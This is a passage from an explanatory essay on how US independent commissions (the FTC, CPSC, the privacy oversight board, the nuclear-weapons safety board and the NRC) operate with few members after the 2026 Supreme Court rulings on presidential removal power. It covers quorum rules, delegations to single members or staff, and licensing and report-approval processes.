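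Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal by the president. *Myers* concerned a law that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster, which is a different restriction from requiring a good reason. She accepted that accountability to the president matters, but thought continuity and impartial administration are also constitutional values. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities had changed from one administration to the next.

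The majority argues persuasively that the FTC exercises executive power. The agency sues companies for billions of dollars, and Slaughter did not try to defend the claim that it has no such power. The dissent is stronger on whether executive power includes an unlimited right to dismiss commissioners, because the text does not settle that question and the two sides read the early history differently.

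Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. He wrote that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. A president would probably veto any attempt to take the powers back, so Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override the veto.

The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the Court did not decide whether companies can challenge the agencies' past decisions on the ground that the removal clause was invalid.

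### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court protected the members of one commission, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. The Federal Reserve Act allows a president to remove governors "for cause". In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three dissenters from *Slaughter* in a five-to-four majority.

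The justices held that Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept independent of the president. Before removing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and allow a response, though this can be in writing. Courts can keep the governor in office while they consider the case. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were sufficient cause for removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

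Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Sotomayor, who joined the *Cook* majority, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the exception should cover only agencies that influence monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might look for founding-era counterparts when it considers other agencies. A counterpart would be hard to find for the FTC and the commissions modelled on it, since Congress created the first modern independent commission only in 1887.

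### What a party-balance rule can still do

*Slaughter* did not strike down the FTC's party-balance rule, which still prevents a president from appointing a fourth Republican. But the rule sets only a maximum and does not require anyone to fill the other two seats. Sotomayor observed that a president can evade it "simply by firing all Commissioners of the opposite party".

Senators have tried to protect minority seats by asking for nominees in pairs, one from each party. In April 2025 several Democrats said they would support Olivia Trusty's nomination to the FCC only if a Democratic nominee also moved forward. In November 2026 Democrats were still asking Trump to renominate Anna Gomez and fill the FCC's other Democratic seat, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026). The minority has little leverage when the president's party can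 confirm its nominees on its own.

A party cap is more useful when combined with a fixed number of votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority, so that a commission needs at least one vote from the minority party. On a five-seat commission with a cap of three and a four-vote requirement, the three majority members could not act if the president dismissed both minority members. The law would have to specify four votes, because those three could satisfy a rule that required two-thirds of the members present.

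This arrangement protects the minority only if the president wants the commission to act. A president who wants less regulation could dismiss the minority members and leave the commission unable to act. Even a president who needs the fourth vote could replace a determined opponent with someone more agreeable. The Senate could refuse to confirm the replacement, but the commission would then remain unable to act.

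### How the FTC keeps a quorum as it shrinks

The FTC has no such voting rule, and its quorum falls as members leave. Under its 2005 rule, a quorum is a majority of the members who are in office and not recused from the case. With four or five members available, three must take part, and with two or three, two must. If only two members are in office and one is recused, the other can decide the case alone. A standing delegation applies when only one member, or none, remains.

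Under this rule, the validity of the commission's votes could depend on whether the March 2025 dismissals were legal. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, were a quorum if they were the only members. But if a court later found that Slaughter and Bedoya had never lawfully left office, the commission would have had four members and needed three for a quorum. Kelley Drye thought Meador's arrival would remove the risk of a court nullifying 2–0 votes. With Meador, the Republicans had three members, enough for a quorum even if the commission still legally had five.

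Holyoak left on 17 November 2025 to become interim US attorney for Utah, and Ferguson and Meador continued as a two-member commission. Under the three-member quorum that the FTC used before 2005, her departure would have left the commission unable to act. A law firm blog post, *FTC Down to Two Commissioners After Former Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, 2025), predicted that little would change.

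The FTC has remained active under its Republican members. In September 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in a case that began in 2023, when Democrats ran the commission. It has also sued Uber, Live Nation and Dollar General over alleged deceptive practices, according to *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

The FTC still had only two members when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. Earlier that year, Trump nominated David MacNeil, the founder of a car floor mat company, as a third Republican, according to the funeral trade association ICCFA's *Washington Update Transition at the FTC Continues*. In November he nominated Chris Mufarrige, the agency's consumer-protection head, for an open seat. The Senate scheduled Mufarrige's hearing for 1 December, as the administration hurried to confirm nominees before Democrats take control of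 Congress in January.

### Six months for two members

The CPSC also has five seats and a cap of three members per party, but Congress wrote its quorum into the statute. Three members are normally a quorum. If vacancies leave only three in office, two are enough. If only two remain, they can act for six months after the vacancy that reduced the commission to two. The table compares the two agencies' rules when nobody is recused.

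| Members in office | FTC quorum | CPSC quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, for six months |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The six-month limit gives the president and the Senate time to find a third member without letting two people run the commission indefinitely. The two-member rule does not help if one of the two leaves.

In May 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, Richard Trumka, Mary Boyle and Alexander Hoehn-Saric, without giving a cause. That left two Republicans, acting chairman Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak. A district court reinstated the Democrats in June, and the appeals court let them stay, but the Supreme Court suspended their reinstatement in July. *And Then There Was One*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, describes these events. The case continued in the appeals court, but *Slaughter* has since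 weakened the Democrats' position considerably.

Dziak resigned on 22 August, according to the legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026). Before he left, he and Feldman used their temporary quorum to issue three directives that gave the chairman nearly all the commission's authority, according to *No Quorum No More* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The delegation would end when the commission regained a quorum. If a second member joined before then, the chairman would need that member's agreement to use the delegated powers, according to the firm's *CPSC a Commission of One and Priorities for the Year Ahead* (2025).

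### The case for acting alone

On 19 August, three days before Dziak's departure, Feldman defended the plan by citing "significant historical precedent" for operating without a quorum. He said the CPSC had relied on delegated authority when it had previously lacked a quorum, according to the Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *CPSC Acting Chairman Feldman Issues Statement on Continuity of Operations* (2025).

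The labour board cases give Feldman some support. In *UC Health*, the court let staff keep powers that the board had delegated before it lost its quorum, and the CPSC likewise made its delegation while it had a lawful quorum. The CPSC's quorum clause also lacks the wording about a "group" that was decisive in *New Process Steel*.

But the court in *UC Health* relied on the board's power to review its regional directors' decisions. Feldman was using the commission's own powers, and no other member was there to review his decisions. Congress had also addressed vacancies that leave two members, and the six-month clause allowed those members to act only temporarily. It is hard to see why Congress would have wanted them to be able to give one person almost the same powers for as long as the vacancies lasted.

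*The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, called the arrangement a "nominal workaround" and questioned whether the agency could adopt, amend or repeal binding rules under it. Enforcement continued, with the CPSC announcing two civil penalty settlements in the first part of 2026, according to *It Takes Three to Quorum*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Settlements are unlikely to test the delegation, because a company that agrees to pay has little reason to dispute the agency's authority.

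No court had ruled on the delegation by about May 2026, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*. If a court finds it invalid, the members now in office could try to ratify Feldman's decisions.

Karen Sessions took office on 19 August 2026 and Brien Lorenze on 8 September. The CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) dates the return of the quorum to Lorenze's arrival. Sessions and Feldman were not a quorum because the six-month period in which two members can form one began with the 2025 vacancies and had long since expired. The two-member provision therefore helps a commission that is losing members but not one that is slowly regaining them.

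The Consumer Product Safety Commission had gone 382 days without a quorum. When Trump nominated Sessions, the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter expected a commission of three Republicans and no Democrats, which the party cap allows. Feldman's term ended in October 2026, but he can stay for up to another year. If he leaves before a fourth member arrives, the other two can act for six months.

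### Other commissions with one member

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, and the National Credit Union Administration have also kept acting with a single member. Trump dismissed the credit union regulator's other two members in April 2025.

In February 2026 Chairman Michael Selig, the only member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, withdrew a proposed rule that would have banned trading in contracts on election results. The commission had voted three to two to issue the proposal in 2024. A full commission with a Republican majority would probably have withdrawn it too, but the minority members could have published their objections.

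The strongest practical reason to let a single member act is that dangerous products can stay on the market if the CPSC cannot act. Most consumer products do not need the agency's approval before they go on sale. A single decision-maker also makes it obvious who is responsible, as it was at the CPSC in early 2026. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that several people in charge can "conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

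A sole member, however, does not have to persuade anyone. No colleague can point out a weak argument before the decision or publish a dissent that a court, Congress or a later commission might use. A one-party commission keeps part of this check if it has at least two members. Ferguson and Meador had to agree before the FTC could act, and members of the same party sometimes disagree, as in FERC's 2014 tie over New England's electricity prices.

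*Slaughter* also weakens the argument that a commission must be small for responsibility to be clear. If the president can dismiss every member at will, voters can hold the president responsible for a five-member commission as easily as for a one-member commission. Members of a full commission could still question a decision and record their objections, if the president tolerated dissent.

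## The privacy and nuclear-weapons safety boards: auditors without a quorum

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's only member could still collect penalties from companies, but two other boards that shrank to one member in 2025 have never had that kind of power. The privacy board (PCLOB) reviews government surveillance, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Department of Energy on safety at its nuclear-weapons sites. Both examine things the public cannot see and report what they find, but neither issues licences or fines. Their staff do much of the examining, so both boards kept producing reports after they lost their quorums in January 2025. Readers disagreed about how much a report is worth without a board's backing.

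### What the privacy board can do

Congress gave the privacy board its present form in 2007, on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks. The board has five members, three of whom make a quorum. They serve six-year terms and can stay for up to a year after their terms expire. The board can review counterterrorism programmes, read classified files and question officials, but it cannot order an agency to change anything.

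The privacy board's advice is valuable because few outsiders have the same access to classified data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and the agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. According to Nextgov, the board's access helped it expose violations in how agencies used this material.

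The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has often been short of members. It had long been inactive when the Senate confirmed four members but no chair, according to Law360's *Senate Revives Privacy Board But Leaves It Leaderless*. The Senate confirmed the chair, David Medine, by 53 votes to 45, almost a year and a half after his nomination, according to FAS's *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2013). In 2017 the board again lacked a quorum and had about eight staff, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). One Republican ran it until the Senate confirmed three more members in October 2018. In 2021 and 2022 its only members were two Democrats.

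### Rules for a board of one

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) adopted its sub-quorum rules on 23 October 2024, thirteen days before the presidential election. Under *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), staff can continue projects that the board opened while it had a quorum. They can request documents, interview officials and take public testimony. They can publish the results as a "Staff Report" if all the remaining members approve and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it.

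While the board lacks a quorum, nobody may issue reports or advice in its name or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. Staff may not ask the head of a department for cooperation, so they must settle disputes over access with lower-level officials. A remaining member can still advise the president or testify to Congress as an individual. If the last member leaves, an acting director manages the office, and staff may not publish oversight reports at all.

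These rules keep staff from choosing their own investigations, but when only one member remains, the requirement for unanimous approval lets that person decide alone. Beth Williams, the Republican who has been the only member since January 2025, can therefore publish or withhold any staff report.

Without a quorum, the board also eventually runs out of work. Williams told a conference that the board was "open for business" but could not officially open new projects until two more members joined her (*Keynote with Beth Williams*, 2025). The projects already open included reviews of Section 702, facial recognition at airports, domestic terrorism and privacy safeguards for Europeans. With only one member, it is also hard to separate the member's individual work from the board's. Williams wanted to examine whether the government had pressed banks to drop disfavoured customers, and said she might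 do so in her individual capacity. PCLOB's *Events and Press* presents a public forum on the subject that December as the board's own event.

### The April 2026 surveillance report

The board approved a new review of Section 702 in December 2024, just before it lost its quorum. Staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April 2026, eighteen days before the law was due to expire. A footnote on the first page of the summary states that no quorum had voted on it.

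Staff concluded that the programme remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that Congress's 2024 reforms had so far improved privacy. Searches by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for information about Americans fell by 87 per cent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Between April and November 2024, 98.5 per cent of these searches followed the rules. Staff worried that paperwork and fear of punishment might discourage agents from making searches that could reveal a threat.

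Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called the report "a BethCLOB report". A commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also treated it as one member's publication. By contrast, The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a legal blog, found a strong case in it for renewing the law. A board spokesperson told the critics that the staff were following rules the board had adopted when it had a quorum.

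That reply answers whether staff could publish, but it is harder to say whether readers should trust the findings, because no other member could challenge them. When the full board reported on Section 702 in 2023, Williams and another Republican, Richard DiZinno, published a long separate statement with their own recommendations, and so did the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin. Franklin told The Record that such statements were the norm and that the board's statute provides for them.

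A dissenting member in 2026 might have pointed out that the FBI's searches for information about Americans had most recently risen by about a third, from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025, according to government figures that Nextgov reported. The rise is small compared with the earlier fall, but it makes the trend look less settled. Staff did disclose that searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839 over the same period.

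Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew the law, which made it easier for critics to dismiss the report as her own view. But the staff's work has not always favoured the agencies they review. In another report, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and has little effect on where the bureau sends its resources.

### The LeBlanc case

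On 21 January 2025 the White House asked two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The White House dismissed them when they did not resign. The administration also dismissed Franklin, who did not join LeBlanc and Felten's February lawsuit, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

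The privacy board's statute, unlike the FTC's, does not protect members from removal. Judge Reggie Walton nevertheless ruled in May 2025 that the president could dismiss the two members only for cause, and ordered their reinstatement. The D.C. Circuit suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The three judges wrote that Congress must use clear language to restrict removal. Courts have occasionally inferred a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses what the executive branch does and advises the president and Congress.

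LeBlanc and Felten also argued that the removals would leave the board without a quorum and unable to do its work. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about the labour board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, and had suspended those reinstatements anyway. In a later brief, described by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025), members of Congress warned that a president who can dismiss members at will can also break the quorum. This had already happened, but the warning is not evidence that Congress legislated against it.

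That October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The June 2026 ruling weakened LeBlanc and Felten's position but did not quite defeat it. A board that only advises might have a better constitutional claim to independence than the FTC, which makes rules and sues companies. LeBlanc and Felten would still have to persuade the judges that Congress had limited removal without saying so in the statute.

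The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026) argued for the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. A few days later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered how *Slaughter* affects removals at two small government boards, according to Birle (2026) in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

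Even a complete court victory for LeBlanc and Felten would no longer restore the privacy board's quorum. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, according to the reinstatement order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Felten's term had already ended, and he could stay on as a holdover only until 29 January 2026. The board would therefore have two members, LeBlanc and Williams, and it needs three for a quorum.

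### Data transfers from Europe

European Union law lets companies send personal data freely to another country if the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that the country protects the data adequately. The EU's highest court struck down the Commission's finding for the United States in 2020, partly because of American surveillance. In October 2022 President Biden responded with Executive Order 14086, which limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved transfers again in July 2023 under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

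PCLOB's *History and Mission* lists the tasks the order gave the privacy board, which include helping to select the review court's judges, checking whether intelligence agencies follow the new safeguards, and examining the complaints process every year. The board advised on the judges and joined the first US–EU review of the arrangement in July 2024. That autumn it opened a project covering the remaining tasks. By February 2025 eight agencies had sent its staff hundreds of pages of material.

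After the board lost its quorum, any findings from that material could appear only as a staff report approved by Williams. She met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, in July 2026 to discuss the board's continuing role.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, had already challenged the Commission's approval in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. The judges counted the privacy board among several layers of American oversight, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. By the time of the ruling, the privacy board had been down to one member for seven months.

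The vacancies did not affect the result because the court considered only whether the United States gave adequate protection "on the date of adoption of the contested decision", as quoted in Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*. That date was in July 2023, when the board had a quorum. The judges left it to the Commission to deal with later changes. The Commission must keep monitoring the American system and can amend or cancel its approval, as noted in SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*.

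The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists four grounds, none of which concerns the privacy board's empty seats. Latombe disputes the independence of the review court's judges and argues that the court lacks a proper basis in law. He also objects to bulk data collection without prior approval, and to the president's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of that collection.

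The vacancies may matter more when the Commission next reviews its approval. It would then have to decide whether a staff report that one member has cleared is an adequate substitute for a review by the board.

### The nuclear board's one-year rule

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because it doubted that the Energy Department could be trusted to supervise its own weapons plants. The board has five seats for nuclear safety experts, of whom no more than three may belong to one party, and three members make a quorum. It oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office. The department and its contractors must give the board prompt access to facilities, staff and information.

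Congress also allowed the chair and one other member to use the board's powers for up to a year after vacancies leave it without a quorum. This is twice as long as two members can act at the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

The arrangement worked the first time the board needed it. The board lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024, but in January 2024 it still formally recommended changes to how the department moves radioactive material around its sites. It had found that Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico was not analysing accidents such as a vehicle falling off a steep cliff. A third member joined before the year ran out.

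The second gap began in January 2025, when the chair, Joyce Connery, left. Thomas Summers became acting chair, and Patricia Lee was the only other member. The one-year period was due to run until January 2026, but Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025. Since 2020 the law has generally let members stay past their terms only to preserve a quorum, which the board did not have.

Board officials told GAO that Congress tightened this rule to ensure turnover among members who were not cooperating. Two assessments in 2018 had blamed a divided board for poor morale and doubts about whether the agency could do its job. All the members from that time have left, but the rule still applied to Summers, whose departure removed one of the two people the one-year arrangement requires.

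The board probably lost its power to make formal recommendations and hold hearings in October 2025, when Summers's departure left it with one member. The GAO (2025) summary had warned that a fall to one member that month would end both powers, and the two-member requirement supports that date. The Spokesman-Review gave January 2026 as the date by which the board would lose its power to make formal recommendations, which would have been right if Summers had stayed.

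A year is also probably too short to replace a member unless the president has already nominated somebody. Summers and Lee each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, and the newest member took office almost two years into hers.

Before he left, Summers delegated limited powers to senior staff, according to DNFSB (2025), including the power to issue reporting requirements for the department to report on a safety problem. The board had lost its quorum nine months earlier. The labour board rulings mainly protect delegations that members make while they still have a quorum, so this one has weaker legal support. A court is unlikely to test it, because these requirements go to another federal department, which could decline to answer.

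The agency continued its inspections, and in June 2025 it had about 110 staff, roughly two-thirds of them in technical posts, with inspectors permanently assigned to five of the ten sites. Lee was still writing to the Energy Secretary in April 2026, when she described what the board had observed during a lapse in government funding (DNFSB, 2026). During the lapse, the department sent home most federal employees of its nuclear-weapons agency while contractors kept working. The board had announced no new members by the time of Lee's letter, according to DNFSB's *Press Releases*.

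### What a board's vote adds

The table compares the documents the two boards can issue.

| Document | Who approves it | Available with one member? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy board report | A majority of a quorum | No | Advises the president and Congress, with any separate statements by members |
| Privacy staff report | All remaining members | Yes, for projects already open | Gives the staff's analysis, marked as lacking a board vote |
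| Nuclear board recommendation | The board, or the chair and one other member for up to a year | No | Requires a written reply from the Energy Secretary |
| Nuclear reporting requirement | The board, or senior staff since October 2025 | Yes, if the delegation is valid | Asks the department for a report or briefing |
| Nuclear inspectors' weekly report | Staff | Yes | Records what inspectors saw, for the board and the public |

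At the privacy board, a vote mainly shows that people with different politics have examined the same secret evidence. LeBlanc made this point in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, saying that a statement from Williams alone would not reflect a "bipartisan, independent review". Much of the evidence on surveillance is classified, so readers cannot check it themselves and have to rely on the people who saw it. When members disagree, readers can see where the evidence is open to dispute.

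The nuclear board's findings depend less on trust in its members than the privacy board's do. It publishes its inspectors' weekly reports, so outsiders can follow conditions at a site without waiting for a vote. Its members are also supposed to be technical experts, and it is usually easier to establish whether a plant has analysed a particular accident than whether a surveillance programme properly balances security and privacy.

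Without a quorum, the nuclear board loses the power to require an answer from the Energy Secretary. It had used this power sparingly, and as of September 2025 its latest recommendation dated from January 2024. The board makes most of its formal criticism in letters. In fiscal year 2024 it sent 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems, 10 of which required the department to report back.

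Department officials told GAO that the state of the board did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it, but board officials feared that the department would take their letters less seriously. Both groups could be right, because the department can keep admitting inspectors while giving less weight to their conclusions.

One of the 2024 letters concerned a plutonium plant planned for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Its designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before any radiation reached them. The board pointed out that other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for a written report and a briefing. If the department had rejected the concern, a board with a quorum could have made a formal recommendation that the Energy Secretary would have had to answer in writing, whereas Lee and the staff can only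 send another letter.

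## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: licences decided by staff and by commissioners

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States. Unlike the nuclear-weapons safety board, which can only write letters about a flawed design, the NRC can stop a commercial reactor by withholding its approval. Technical staff do most of the work for an approval. Until June 2026, the five commissioners, or judges acting for them, checked that work at a hearing before the NRC issued a construction permit. The commissioners then handed the hearing to the staff and ended that check.

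### From application to permit

A developer usually needs a construction permit first and an operating licence later. It can also apply for a combined licence that covers both, or for an early site permit, which settles questions about the location in advance.

Staff first decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If it is, they accept it, which is called docketing. They then study the design and site and write a safety evaluation and an environmental review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts established by Congress, gives the commission a second opinion on safety.

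Opponents can ask for a contested hearing on specific safety, security or environmental issues. These disputes are heard by an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which normally has one member with legal experience and two with technical expertise. Under NRC rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, two members are a quorum only if one is the legal member. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners. In February 2026 a board was due to hear challenges to Long Mott, a multi-reactor plant planned for a Dow chemical site in Texas, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026).

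The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objects. Congress added this "mandatory hearing" in 1957 because the NRC's predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its licensing seemed too secretive. The act does not define "hearing", and for decades the NRC treated the mandatory hearing as a final check, in which the commissioners or a licensing board assessed whether the staff's review was adequate. Only the applicant and the staff took part, according to JD Supra.

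If the NRC does not decide, the developer cannot build, even if staff have finished part of the review. When staff completed Long Mott's environmental assessment, the Breakthrough Institute's *Long Mott Environmental Assessment Marks Progress Toward Modernized NRC Environmental Reviews* noted that construction still depended on the safety review, and operation on a separate approval. Delay therefore costs the applicant money, while people living near the site face no new risk. At FERC, by contrast, delay lets an electricity rate take effect. A reactor that is already running can continue under its old licence until the NRC decides, provided its operator applies for renewal in time.

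### Two votes out of three

The NRC's statute, published by govinfo, sets a quorum of three members and allows two of them to bind the agency, as at the FCC. If only three members are in office, any one of them can prevent a decision by staying away.

The commissioners vote mostly in writing. Staff send them a paper with a recommendation, and each commissioner returns a vote with comments. The commission's secretary then issues a memorandum with the majority's decision and instructions for staff. For rules and formal orders, the commissioners confirm their written votes at a short public meeting.

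There is little public information on how long this takes. The NRC's published milestones traditionally ended at the staff's final safety evaluation, so they left out the commissioners' review. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), a report by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports advanced reactors, recommended adding commission review time to the schedules and setting default timelines for decisions.

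### The Kemmerer permit

TerraPower, a company chaired by Bill Gates, applied in 2024 to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The plant would use liquid sodium as coolant and produce 345 megawatts, or up to 500 for short periods by drawing on heat stored in molten salt, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The table shows who was responsible for each step.

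| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Application | TerraPower | March 2024 |
| Docketing | Staff | 14 May 2024 |
| Final environmental statement | Staff | October 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | Staff | 1 December 2025 |
| Mandatory hearing, on written evidence | Commissioners | Between December 2025 and March 2026 |
| Vote to authorise the permit | Commissioners | 4 March 2026 |
| Issue of the permit | Staff | Expected within about a week of the vote |
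| Application for an operating licence | TerraPower | Planned for 2027 or early 2028 |

The docketing and safety-evaluation dates come from the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026), and the environmental statement from the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues final environmental approval for TerraPower's SMR* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced in *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years For TerraPower* (2026) that the commissioners had authorised staff to issue the permit. WyoFile, a Wyoming news site, reported the remaining steps.

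Staff had expected to finish the safety evaluation in August 2026, 27 months after docketing. They finished in 18 months and 11 per cent under budget, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own figures. The commissioners then took another 93 days for their review, the hearing and the vote, so voting alone took less time than that.

### Down to three members

The commission nearly lost its quorum while staff were reviewing Kemmerer. It had three Democrats and two Republicans when President Trump took office in January 2025 (Camacho, 2026, *How the NRC lost its independence*). Shortly after 6 p.m. on Friday 13 June, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chair, that his position was terminated. Hanson, who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce, saw the message on Monday and called the dismissal illegal. The NRC's statute permits removal for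 the same three reasons as the FTC's, but the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* has since made that protection very hard to enforce.

The term of the chair, David Wright, a Republican, ended on 30 June. NRC commissioners cannot stay on after their terms expire, so his departure left three members: Annie Caputo, a Republican, and Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, both Democrats. On 28 July the Senate confirmed Wright for a new term. The next day Caputo told colleagues that she would resign once he was sworn in.

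Her timing preserved the quorum. If she had left immediately, the commission would have had two members until Wright took the oath. Instead it had three members, apart from any brief overlap, until Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver, both Republicans, joined in December. One illness or resignation during those five months would have left it unable to vote.

Democrats held two of the three seats throughout this period and could have outvoted the Republican member. The president could have dismissed them as he had dismissed Hanson, but the commission could not then have approved the reactors his administration wanted. The fixed quorum probably gave the opposition party some protection.

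The shortage does not appear to have delayed Kemmerer, because the application was with the staff until December. If the commission had lost another member that autumn and the seat had stayed empty, TerraPower would have had a finished safety evaluation but nobody able to authorise its permit.

Caputo cited family reasons for leaving. Two people with firsthand knowledge told Camacho that she also felt passed over for the chair and was resigning either in protest or to avoid being fired. The three-member period therefore had several causes, beginning with Hanson's removal.

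### Deadlines without automatic approval

Congress had already tried to speed up licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 set deadlines for certain combined licences, all counted from the date the application is docketed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) told applicants that its staff must finish the safety and environmental reviews within 18 months, and that the agency must complete any hearings within two years and make a final decision within 25 months.

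In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump told the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on any new reactor and one year for a final decision on renewing an existing licence. The deadlines may be paused only for failures by the applicant. He also told the agency to cut staff, although licensing teams could grow, and to reduce the safeguards committee "to the minimum necessary" to meet its legal duties.

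If the NRC misses a deadline, the applicant still has no licence and cannot build, so the public keeps the protection of the old default. The penalty for lateness is a fixed cap on the hourly fees that the NRC charges applicants. According to the order, hourly billing slows reviews. The agency wrote the caps into its 2026 fee rule, according to GAO (2026). Once a review reaches its cap, the NRC cannot charge for further work, which gives it a new financial reason to finish.

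The 18-month limit also left almost no time for commissioners to vote. Counted from docketing, Kemmerer's 18 months would have ended on 14 November 2025, about two weeks before the staff finished and nearly four months before the vote. The NRC's new milestones at first only partly fixed this. The agency's *NEIMA Milestone Schedules of Requested Activities of the Commission* acknowledged that they still measured the time to a safety evaluation, whereas the order sets a deadline for the final decision. To meet that deadline, the agency would also have to shorten its hearings.

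### The commissioners give up their check

The mandatory hearing had already changed several times. Licensing boards ran the early hearings, some of which lasted years, and in 2010 the commissioners decided to conduct hearings for combined licences themselves, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). In 2024 Hanson, as chair, asked the agency's lawyers to simplify the process. The commissioners then adopted a hearing based entirely on written evidence, which they used for Kemmerer.

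On 8 June 2026 the commissioners delegated the mandatory hearing to the agency's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the hearing is now a public meeting held near the proposed site about 30 days after docketing. Staff and the applicant describe the project, and members of the public can speak for up to five minutes each. Staff publish a summary and accept written comments for two weeks.

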